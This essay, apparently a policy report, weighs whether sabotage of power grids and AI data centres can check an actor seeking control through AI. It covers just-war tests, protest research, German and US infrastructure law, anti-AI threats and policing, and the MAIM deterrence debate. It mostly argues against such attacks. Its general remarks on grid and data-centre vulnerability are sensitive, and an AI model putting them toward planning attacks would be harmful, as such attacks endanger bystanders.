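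*Proportionality* compares the harm to bystanders with the good that the attack can be expected to do. Let H be the harm to bystanders, B the harm that the attack might prevent, and p the amount by which it raises the chance of preventing it. At a minimum, the test requires

p × B > H

If a blackout would kill 5,000 people and raise the chance of success by one percentage point, the harm prevented would have to be worse than 500,000 deaths to justify the attack. Many philosophers would require it to be worse still, because they think killing people is worse than failing to save them. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship could consider it so harmful that even a tiny increase in the chance of success seemed to justify the attack, and people who have already decided to attack are poorly placed to estimate that harm.

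*Last resort* requires that every less harmful method would fail. Arridge thinks the strict version of this rule is unfair to victims. Suppose you could stop an attacker by hitting him hard or by tickling him with a feather, but could not have known he was ticklish. The strict rule would forbid the blow. Arridge would allow it, because a culpable attacker cannot expect such careful protection from the victim. This is persuasive when only the attacker gets hurt. But a hospital patient harmed by a blackout has attacked nobody, and can still demand that saboteurs try every less harmful method first.

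The remaining test, *prospect of success*, is hard to meet on the historical record. None of the best-known grid attacks outside war is known to have won a concession.

### If an actor has closed every lawful route

The case for resistance becomes much stronger if the controlling actor has cancelled elections, taken over the courts and banned strikes. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people may resist a ruler who leaves them no lawful remedy. Benatar's presumption against illegal methods applies to democracies, so it would be much weaker here. The last-resort condition would also be easier to meet, although somebody would still have to judge whether the lawful routes had closed or whether an emergency government was about to restore them.

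Other objections would remain. The residents would be victims of the seizure, and someone else taking over their country would not make them liable to harm. The attack might also be less likely to work against an actor that no longer needed the public.

Just-war theory also traditionally requires legitimate authority, which would be hard but not impossible to establish after a coup. An ousted elected government or a broad movement would have a better claim to act for the public than a secret cell. A general strike has an advantage here because the strikers choose to take part and can keep essential services going.

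Resistance would be easiest to justify morally if it stopped the actor's AI without cutting off the public's electricity. Staff who refused to operate the machines would come close to this. A blackout could be justified only if it were very likely to end a great wrong and the resistance had no less harmful way to end it. Historical cases that clearly meet these conditions are hard to find.

### How destructive tactics affect public support

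In experiments, destructive tactics generally make the groups that use them less popular. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants expressed less support for a movement when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. In the later experiments, participants saw such actions as immoral, felt less connection to the activists and then identified with them less.

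Destructive tactics can nevertheless help more moderate groups in the same movement, which researchers call a positive *radical flank effect*. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on this effect with 2,772 participants. Participants first read about a group in the movement that either held peaceful marches or used radical tactics, and then all read the same description of a moderate group. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

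On average, people who had read about radical tactics supported the moderates slightly more than those who had not. Their average support was 5.25 compared with 5.01 in the animal rights experiment, and 73 compared with 69, on a different scale, in the climate experiment. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read about the radicals would support the moderates more strongly about 54 per cent of the time. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals' tactics also reduced support for their own group from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

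Simpson and colleagues found that the moderates seemed less extreme compared with the radicals, and that radical tactics did not reduce support for the movement's wider aims. They acknowledge that their design may favour this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Outside an experiment, people may hear about the radicals long before they hear about the moderates, or fail to tell the two groups apart.

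Moderates may win more support if they actively distance themselves from radicals. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found this effect for moderate climate activists.

Studies of real protests suggest that any benefit is temporary and depends on people's politics. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, articles in both left- and right-leaning outlets became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future. Reader comments became more favourable in left-leaning outlets but less favourable in right-leaning ones. The gains did not last.

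*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that Just Stop Oil's disruptive protests in Britain did not turn the public against climate policy. Their effects on support for the climate movement and on state repression were less clear. But the group mostly blocked roads and disrupted events, and Berglund and colleagues cite a review which concluded that property destruction reduces support for climate policy and helps the state justify repression.

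Violence can also shift elections. *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention* cites research linking violent protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 to white voters moving towards the Republicans.

Participants in the experiments read about damage to other people's property and did not lose power themselves. Residents who had spent four days in a freezing flat would probably be much angrier with the people responsible, and might be less careful to distinguish them from peaceful campaigners against AI.

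## How do governments protect power and data centres?

Public anger after a blackout also pushes governments to act. In January 2026, less than three weeks after power was restored in Berlin following an attack, Germany's governing parties agreed on a law to protect critical infrastructure, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Gesetzentwurf* (2026). The attack may have sped up the agreement, but a 2022 EU directive already required such a law, and Germany had missed the October 2024 deadline.

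Protection can make attacks less likely to succeed, or make their effects shorter. Suppose that a region faces n attempted attacks a year, that a share s of them succeed, and that each success leaves N people without power for an average of t days. The expected disruption, in person-days a year, is

n × s × N × t

Fences, guards, police work and prison sentences reduce n and s. Spare equipment and repair crews reduce t. Halving the repair time does as much good as preventing half the attacks. Faster repair also helps after storms, and it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance where the damage will be.

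### What Germany's law requires

Germany's law implementing Directive (EU) 2022/2557 took effect on 17 March 2026 and set the country's first minimum standards for physical protection across sectors, according to Schmidt (2026). It covers ten sectors, including energy, water, health and information technology (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557*, 2026). An installation normally counts as critical if it supplies at least 500,000 people. Legal 500's *Neue Resilienzpflichten für die öffentliche Hand* (2026) puts the number of affected operators at about 2,000.

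Most of these operators must register their installations, assess the risks at least every four years and write a plan for dealing with them. Taylor Wessing's *Das neue KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (2026) lists access controls, emergency plans and staff training among the measures they need, and reports fines of up to €1 million for breaking the rules. But the law does not set fence heights or fuel reserves. Mondaq's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that operators choose measures that suit them, because a hospital needs different protection from a power grid. How well this works will depend on how closely regulators check the operators' choices.

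It is too early to tell, because the first risk assessments are due in April 2027 at the earliest, and the first plans a month later, according to a timetable from kommunen.nrw.

The law also has large gaps. It sets no explicit duties for state and local governments, and it largely exempts the foreign and defence ministries. An association of rural districts thinks the threshold of 500,000 people is too high, because many rural utilities fall below it. Berlin's grid operator serves a whole city, but an attack on a smaller, exempt utility could cut power to as many people as the January attack did. The states can close part of this gap by adding installations they supervise.

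Operators of critical data centres must register, but the law exempts them from its rules on risk assessments and protection plans. Separate cybersecurity legislation covers them instead and also requires some physical protection. An installation counts as critical only if it matters to a service for the general public, so a data centre used only to train AI models might not qualify. A government ordinance is meant to settle such questions, and CMS's *KRITIS Ordinance* describes a draft of it.

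### What American rules require

The United States has no single equivalent of the German law. NERC writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and a federal regulator approves them. After the Metcalf attack in 2013, the regulator ordered a standard on physical security. Owners must identify which of their sites matter most to the stability of the wider grid, have someone independent check the list and prepare a protection plan for each site on it.

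An attack can black out a county without threatening the wider grid, so this standard leaves out many locally important sites. After the Moore County attack, the regulator asked whether the standard should cover more of them, and in 2023 NERC advised against extending it for the time being. State regulators oversee most local networks, and their rules vary. Krejsa, citing a 2019 federal audit, writes that federal cybersecurity oversight covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the electricity system.

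Utilities also help each other recover. Under an agreement drawn up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, participating American companies must sell spare transformers to any member whose own are destroyed in a terrorist attack. Utilities routinely send each other repair crews after storms as well.

American data centres belong to the information technology sector, which the federal government classes as critical infrastructure. That status mainly brings warnings and advice, and there seems to be no general federal standard for guarding private data centres. Britain made data centres a separate category of critical infrastructure in 2024, mainly so that the government could help them in an emergency.

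In practice, American companies hire their own guards, and local police answer the emergency calls. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a Police1 article by a veteran of policing and national security, warns that officers may not learn how important a site is until they reach its gate. It recommends that companies and police plan together before an emergency.

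### Why nobody can guard a whole grid

Germany's long-distance transmission network has about 37,000 kilometres of lines. Keeping one guard on every kilometre day and night would take about 185,000 people, since each post needs about five to cover shifts, holidays and illness. That is roughly as many people as serve in the German armed forces, and it excludes the much longer local networks. Cameras and drones let each guard watch a longer stretch, but someone still has to reach the site in time to stop an attack.

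The German gas and water industry association welcomed the new law but said complete protection against determined attackers was impossible, according to tab's *DVGW begrüßt Verabschiedung des KRITIS-Dachgesetzes im Bundestag* (2026). Governments therefore protect a few important sites closely and rely on redundancy and quick repairs for the rest.

A data centre is much easier to protect than a grid because it stands on one fenced site and its owner can usually afford guards. If data centres become more secure while households stay as exposed as before, blackouts will give opponents even less leverage over the controlling actor. Britain's coal stocks gave Thatcher's government similar protection in 1984.

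Guards and fences offer less protection against a foreign army. Police1 cites a Reuters report that a Ukrainian strike in October 2026 caused a fire and stopped work at a Russian data centre housing two AI supercomputers owned by the technology company Yandex. Russia was in the fifth year of a full-scale war and had extensive air defences.

### Punishing attackers and catching them early

The United States and Germany both try to deter sabotage with prison sentences. American federal law allows up to 20 years for seriously damaging an energy facility, or life if someone dies. German law has traditionally allowed up to five years for disrupting a public utility, or ten in especially serious cases. Criminologists generally find that the chance of arrest deters people more than the length of the sentence, and police have made few arrests for the best-known attacks on power grids.

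The authorities have had more success when someone has warned them. In 2021 a member of the public told the FBI about a man's online posts, and the FBI arrested him before he could attack an Amazon data centre, according to Data Center Frontier's *Foiled Plot to Attack Amazon Reflects Changing Nature of Data Center Threats*. In June 2026 a suspect's mother called the police about an alleged plot to attack an event at the White House, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. Five people face charges of conspiracy to commit murder, and the group's alleged grievances included data centres.

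Both warnings came from ordinary people, so the police have a practical reason to stay on good terms with the communities that oppose data centres. Someone there may be the first to notice a neighbour or relative becoming dangerous.

### How violent is the opposition to AI?

Opposition to AI in the United States has produced many threats but very few attacks. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) reviewed the record for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It found two attacks that met its definition of terrorism, both in April 2026, and neither killed anyone, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

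On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son were at home. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, the city had approved a zoning change for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. Police had not arrested anyone by the time of the CSIS study.

On 10 April an attacker set fire to the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Prosecutors have charged a 20-year-old man, who allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. He has pleaded not guilty.

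McCabe found no connection between the two April attacks and no organisation running a campaign. Vandals had also destroyed more than 240 AI-equipped number-plate cameras by early September. The April attacks endangered people, but neither interrupted an AI system, so they provide little evidence about whether sabotage can restrain those who control one. McCabe would be more worried if attackers began to copy one another, or if more opponents of AI came to believe that protests and elections could not stop AI.

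Threats are much more common. CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports from the previous year, according to ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. About 70 cases involved alleged threats, intimidation or planned assaults, and construction sites also received more than ten bomb threats. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳* adds that a threat in April made thousands of workers leave a site in Utah, and that this happened again a month later. Police found nothing either time. The threats took up hundreds of hours of police time, but apart from the Indianapolis shooting they hardly ever led to violence.

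Police reports are an imperfect measure, since people may report more threats just because they have become more nervous. Some of the anger is also based on mistakes. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* reports that officials in Tyrone Township, Michigan, received messages saying they should be dismembered for selling out to data-centre developers. Nobody was developing a data centre there, and the township had a moratorium on them.

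### How police came to monitor opponents of data centres

American police were treating opposition to data centres as a security risk before the April attacks. In December 2025 a *fusion centre* in Philadelphia, an intelligence office where local, state and federal agencies share information, warned that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres in the region. The Intercept, an investigative news site, obtained the warning and reported it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026).

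The warning listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment to the American constitution protects free speech and peaceful assembly. The online posts that worried the office included a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*.

Some other posts discussed burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The office had "medium confidence" that data centres in the region could face attacks, but said it had no specific information about any plan. In ArcaMax's version of the story, the police said they share such reports to raise awareness of possible threats and improve public safety.

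Investigating a post about explosives is reasonable, but treating protest as a warning sign is likely to produce many false alarms. About 640,000 Americans belong to Facebook groups that oppose data centres, according to a report cited in The Nation's *The Accidental Activists of Data Center Alley*. Suppose ten of them were planning violence, and the police had a test that identified 90 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else. The test would flag nine dangerous people and about 6,400 harmless ones. A real test based on online posts would probably be much less accurate.

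WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, according to MLXIO's summary of its story. The documents use the label "anti-tech extremism" for violence against AI and the technology industry. The stated concern is that different kinds of extremists may unite around the issue. In April, a Colorado notice that CNN saw warned that hostility to technology appealed to anarchists, environmental extremists and white supremacists.

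That same month, the police force that protects Congress circulated a note whose stated purpose, according to *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics*, was to inform officers about threats and attacks probably linked to grievances over data centres. Legislators had some reason to be concerned, since Gibson, like them, was an elected official.

Researchers who study anti-technology extremism think it is real but much narrower than opposition to AI. Mauro Lubrano, who has written a book on it, traces much of its current thinking to Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who carried out bombings in the United States from 1978 to 1995. In The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026), Lubrano and another researcher, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, warned against confusing extremism with organised opposition to data centres or calls for regulation. McCabe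 also advises the authorities not to treat peaceful opposition as a sign of radicalisation.

### The Justice Department's warning about foreign influence

In September 2026 the Justice Department warned that citizens and non-citizens could be prosecuted for publicly furthering a foreign power's goals without notifying the government. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the warning extended to public demonstrations. The warning did not name any particular protest. Klippenstein, a journalist critical of the policy, believes it was aimed at opponents of AI. His reason is that two days earlier President Trump had begun a series of posts describing opposition to data centres as a conspiracy that pleased only China.

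American law has long required people to register or notify the government if they act under a foreign government's direction or control. This does not apply to people who merely agree with a foreign government, so an ordinary resident who campaigns against a data centre breaks no law, even if China would also like to stop it. But a vague warning may frighten people who do not know this.

Republicans in Congress had asked for action in June. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Justice Department that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to manipulate American opinion on data centres. He pointed to left-wing groups linked to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, and complained that nobody in the network had faced charges for failing to register as a foreign agent. Republican leaders of a House committee asked the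 FBI and the White House for a briefing about similar concerns.

Foreign influence is unlikely to explain most of the opposition to data centres. In a CNN poll in September, almost nine in ten Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing number of data centres. In northern Virginia, The Nation found campaigners in their fifties and sixties who mostly wanted to protect their homes, and some of them refused to criticise AI. Foreign governments do try to influence American politics, though, and investigators can legitimately look into secret payments for propaganda.

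### Does sabotage strengthen the people it is meant to weaken?

Sabotage can help its intended victim by giving the victim an excuse for new powers. Let L be the loss that an attack causes the controlling actor, G the value of the new powers to that actor, and g the amount by which the attack raises the chance of getting them. The attack leaves the actor better off if

g × G > L

The January blackout in Berlin caused no known loss to any AI developer, so L was close to zero. If the attack made it even slightly easier for those who control AI to gain useful powers, it was counterproductive as a check on them.

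After the attack, Germany moved to publish less about its infrastructure. The January deal limited what the government publishes, to keep sensitive information from people who might misuse it. In November the interior ministry proposed further restrictions on freedom of information. Writing for the independent infrastructure group AG KRITIS, Atug (2026) argues in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Anpassung von Transparenz-, Veröffentlichungs- und Informationspflichten* that existing law already keeps confidential data secret. A colleague adds that saboteurs don't need information requests, while journalists and members of parliament use them to find out whether operators maintain their equipment.

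Germany is also considering a cybersecurity law that would give the state deep access to computer systems and data. The technology industry association Bitkom (2026) agreed that the state needed to respond better to threats, but warned that the law could create new security risks and burden companies that had done nothing wrong. The Berlin attack does not fully explain these measures, because officials were also worried about Russian sabotage and cyberattacks.

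The link between the attacks and government monitoring of critics is weaker in the United States. Philadelphia's warning came before the April attacks, and the Justice Department cited foreign influence instead of sabotage. Governments that want to watch their critics can find reasons other than sabotage. The violence probably made existing monitoring easier to defend and may have helped it spread.

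Emporia, Kansas, provides the clearest example of threats harming lawful opponents. After city leaders received death threats, the city moved two meetings online in August 2026 and cancelled public comments at both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kansas town silences public comment on gigawatt AI data center* (2026). Residents could still write or phone, but the council discussed a petition for a public vote on banning data centres without hearing from the public in the meeting. The mayor said the threats did not seem to come from local people.

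But most lawful campaigns continued. According to a count cited by The Nation, local groups disrupted at least 75 data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, and 45 more, worth $68 billion, in the second. The April attacks came at the start of the second quarter, but two quarters are too few to show that the attacks caused the decline. In September, officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, voted 7 to 1 to pause decisions on data centres for a year.

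The effect of new government powers also depends on who the controlling actor is. If it is a company, the government may use the powers to protect or restrain it, but an actor that runs the government gets the powers itself. An American president can already declare a grid security emergency after an attack, which allows the energy secretary to give grid operators orders that last up to 15 days and can be renewed. A responsible government could use such orders to keep hospitals running, but a controlling actor might use them to give its own data centres priority for electricity.

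The danger of helping an actor by giving it an excuse to take new powers is greatest while judges and voters can still refuse it those powers. An actor that had already silenced the courts and abolished elections would hardly need an excuse. Its opponents also have safer ways to resist while judges and voters can still refuse it.

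## Can rival states check each other by threatening data centres?

A foreign government can threaten a controlling actor even after that actor has silenced its own judges and voters, because the actor's police and censors cannot stop foreign officials and armies from organising against it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this kind of threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in early 2025. Hendrycks directs the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), fear of sabotage by rivals deters a state from seeking dominance through AI.

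### Why a lead in AI might provoke sabotage

The theory is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the only state to have it could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Those rivals would not be reassured by promises of good behaviour. Russia, for example, would not trust an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful purposes. A state that lost control of its AI could also endanger every other country, including its allies. Other governments therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

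Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. The leading countries might be only months apart when it begins, but research at machine speed could widen that lead into a gap in power that the slower country could never close.

MAIM also assumes that AI projects are hard to defend. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could reduce these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the AI race.

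Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to use this vulnerability to create stability. A rival could respond with anything from covert interference that slows a project to open attacks that destroy equipment or, in the extreme case, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response would give the target a chance to back down. Governments would also discuss which projects they could not tolerate, allow some inspection, and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

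The oddest part of the proposal is that governments should avoid protecting their own AI projects too well. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for this in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, however, in that a state would act before its rival finished its project, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They want the arrangement to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable that each side can verify.

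### What a threat needs in order to deter

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI is an American organisation that wants the world to be able to halt the development of superintelligence. Three of the conditions concern the *red line*, the step that would trigger a response. Reaching the forbidden goal must require crossing the line, outsiders must be able to see when someone crosses it, and both sides must know where it is. The state making the threat also needs the means to carry it out and the will to accept the consequences. The threatened damage must outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target must care about what it stands to lose and gain.

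MIRI's example is the American effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. The United States deliberately leaves its exact response vague, but everyone would recognise an invasion. The response could include military intervention and severe economic harm, and American leaders hope the damage to China would outweigh the value it places on Taiwan.

A state can deter a rival by *denial*, which means convincing it that its attempt would fail, or by *punishment*, which means threatening harm that would outweigh the gains from success. Sabotaging a rival's AI project is denial, while attacking its other industries because it would not stop the project is punishment. According to MIRI, denial tends to be more stable, but only if the rival believes it would almost certainly fail.

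### Could anyone see the danger in time?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. MIRI objects that this leaves very little room for error, because a rival would have to notice the recursion, confirm it and act before it produced a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja read this as a worry that a recursion could last only days or weeks, and reply that most projections put it at months to years. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so this disagreement rests entirely on forecasts.

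States may also approach the line so gradually that no one can say when they crossed it. AI already speeds up the work of human researchers, and a company could hand over a little more of that work each month. No single step would look like a reason for war. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, so a rival might have to object to normal commercial progress. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a model considerably more capable after its main training.

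Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American grid. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a government can judge how bad a cyberattack was after it happens, whereas under MAIM it would have to judge a danger that had not yet appeared.

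Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that a rival's progress would be hard to detect. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. Arnold also expects China to observe American companies more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones, because Chinese companies work closely with a secretive state. A government could also use what it learned by spying on a rival's progress to catch up, so the rival would have good reason to keep its spies out.

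The fear of missing a real breakthrough could make mistaken attacks common. Let r be the chance that a rival's project is about to give it a decisive lead, L the loss if it does, and W the expected cost of attacking. If the attack would certainly work, a calculating government attacks when

r × L > W

A government that considered domination 20 times worse than the consequences of an attack would strike as soon as the probability that a rival project was about to succeed rose above 5 per cent. If it always struck at about that point, roughly 19 out of 20 of its attacks would hit projects that were not about to succeed.

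*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the race to superintelligence, and argue that MAIM's inspections and talks would make mistakes less likely. They are right that governments would spy on each other and fear the worst even without MAIM. But threatening sabotage could give each side a reason to hide more.

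MIRI also considers the plan for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to let inspectors in, but without inspectors the threatening state may be unable to tell when the rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. That state could instead threaten targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival agreed to inspections. MIRI considers this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

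### How many sites would an attacker have to stop?

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that current projects are vulnerable because they need enormous data centres. Both claims may be true, because interrupting one project is much easier than depriving a country of advanced AI. A single developer may keep much of its compute on one campus, but even the largest campus holds only a small share of the world's total. For MAIM to work, an attacker would have to stop a project and prevent it from restarting elsewhere.

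This becomes much harder as the number of suitable sites grows. Suppose that a project could continue at any one of n sites, and that an attempt to stop each site has an independent chance a of succeeding. The chance of stopping the project is then

aⁿ

If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each site, it has a 73 per cent chance of stopping a project that could run at any of three sites, but only a 35 per cent chance if there are ten. The real chance could be lower, because the first attack would warn the other sites. It could be higher if the project needed several sites working together, since losing any of them might stop it.

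In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers may learn to train models across scattered or hidden data centres. A defender of MAIM, replying to the article, suggested that states could agree to keep their compute centralised so that each could still stop the other. The defender also counted stealing a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between two countries without damaging anything. Wildeford and Delaney also mention theft, but as a reason to doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

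Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that MAIM would require AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and other private groups, but open enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. This is difficult because a company cannot easily choose who will find its weaknesses. A foreign government could also mistake security improvements meant to stop thieves for preparation for a bid for dominance.

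### Would a government risk war to stop an AI project?

People currently regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney think this would have to change before threats of sabotage became believable. They also note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war, and the United States could strengthen that preference by promising massive retaliation, which would deter China from carrying out its threat of sabotage.

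Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes, and they point out that mutual nuclear destruction would have sounded absurd as a policy in 1930. They reject the RAND paper's description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". They think the description fits the bid for total power, and they regard sabotage as self-defence. Yet the sabotaging state would have to persuade others that the bid was real, using evidence it might want to keep secret. If it acted before other countries shared its fears, most of them would probably see it as the aggressor.

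Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the target needs to know who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney treat the difficulty of identifying an attacker as a weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that identification doesn't matter, because the purpose is to disable a project and the risk of sabotage can itself deter. Anonymous sabotage may be enough to delay a project, but it makes bargaining harder. If equipment fails without explanation, the target may blame bad luck or the wrong country, and it will not know what concession would prevent the next failure. Escalating step by step makes sense only if the target knows who is escalating and why.

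Domestic politics could also prevent a settlement. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that American politicians might reject a deal with China that would benefit both countries, because opponents could call it giving in to blackmail.

Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND paper, doubts that governments will face such a stark choice. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to affect some fields long before others, so that no single moment would give one state an unbeatable lead. He writes that American officials mostly think they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the idea behind MAIM as an example of hype about how AI could transform deterrence. If these critics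 are right, sabotage would be less tempting and the threat of it less believable. But Mazarr accepts that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden loss of power could still act recklessly.

### Does sabotage end a project or only delay it?

MIRI argues that sabotage would usually only delay AI development, because developers can restart interrupted work and restore an earlier version of a damaged model. It also cites Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010 and damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment equipment, but probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In two series of tabletop exercises about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both countries' AI programmes continued more slowly. MIRI had yet to see an exercise in which sabotage, or even open attack, stopped AI development. It admits that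 the sample is small, and the results of such exercises depend heavily on their designers' assumptions.

Rehman et al. raise a deeper problem with threatening sabotage, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses essentially what sabotage would have destroyed. If it goes ahead, it might at least succeed.

A simple model shows when the threat could still work. Let V be the value of a successful project to the state, I the further investment needed, and p the chance of sabotage. After sabotage the state keeps a fraction d of the project's value, and it also suffers further harm E, such as economic damage or a wider conflict. Continuing is then worth

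(1 − p)V + pdV − I − pE

If giving up is worth zero, the state should give up when

p > (V − I) / ((1 − d)V + E)

The next table sets V at 100 and I at 10. These values are only illustrations.

| Effect of sabotage on the project | Further harm (E) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Ends it | 0 | 90% |
| Ends it | 100 | 45% |
| Halves its value | 0 | Even certain sabotage is not enough |
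| Halves its value | 100 | 60% |

If sabotage would only halve the project's value, the state can expect the attack and still find the project worth continuing. MIRI therefore thinks MAIM would have to rely on punishment, through attacks on things other than AI, which would make it more dangerous than its supporters hope.

The model also assumes that a state loses nothing by giving up. If it expects its rival to carry on and dominate it, giving up brings a loss S, which adds to V − I in the formula. With S at 50, even an attack that was certain to happen and ended the project would not deter the state unless it also caused further harm of more than 40. Each government needs assurance that the other will stop too, which a threat alone cannot provide.

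Real leaders may be more cautious than this calculation implies. MIRI accepts that a government might not gamble a huge investment on a project that would probably fail, even if the prize seemed to justify the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats can be useful without stopping a project, by pushing a state towards less alarming research and making it spend money on protection. A state that refused all talks and inspections would also reveal its intentions, giving its rivals a better justification for stronger action.

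A rival might only need to delay the leader. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI between 2022 and 2025. An attack that set the leader back nine months, roughly the effect of permanently losing half its compute, would put a follower six months behind three months ahead. The former leader would then have the same motive to attack. Repeated sabotage could keep two countries roughly level, as it did in the exercises, but each attack would risk starting a war.

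The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as a comparison, lasted decades. Iran enriched more uranium after Stuxnet than before it. A 2015 deal limited enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief, until the United States left it in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Sabotage and bombing delayed the programme, but Iran did not give it up, and Iran's enemies kept attacking it. An AI project might recover faster, because copying a model to another site is easier than replacing enrichment equipment.

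### What the strikes of 2026 showed

On 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged another data centre in Bahrain. Clancy and Naugle report that the damage caused regional outages, but they don't say how long the outages lasted or when the sites fully recovered.

About a month later, Iran warned that it considered American companies in the Gulf legitimate military targets. Its list included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia, along with the manufacturers Boeing and GE and the military software company Palantir. Iran then threatened to destroy OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates. It did not carry out these threats during the period Clancy and Naugle describe.

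The strikes show that a state at war will attack data centres. Clancy and Naugle conclude that expensive sites full of sensitive equipment are vulnerable to cheap long-range drones, which supports the claim that AI is hard to defend. But the strikes are a poor test of MAIM. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether stopping an AI project justified starting one. There is no sign that it attacked the Amazon sites because it thought someone was about to build superintelligence there. Most American AI compute was in the United States, far from the fighting.

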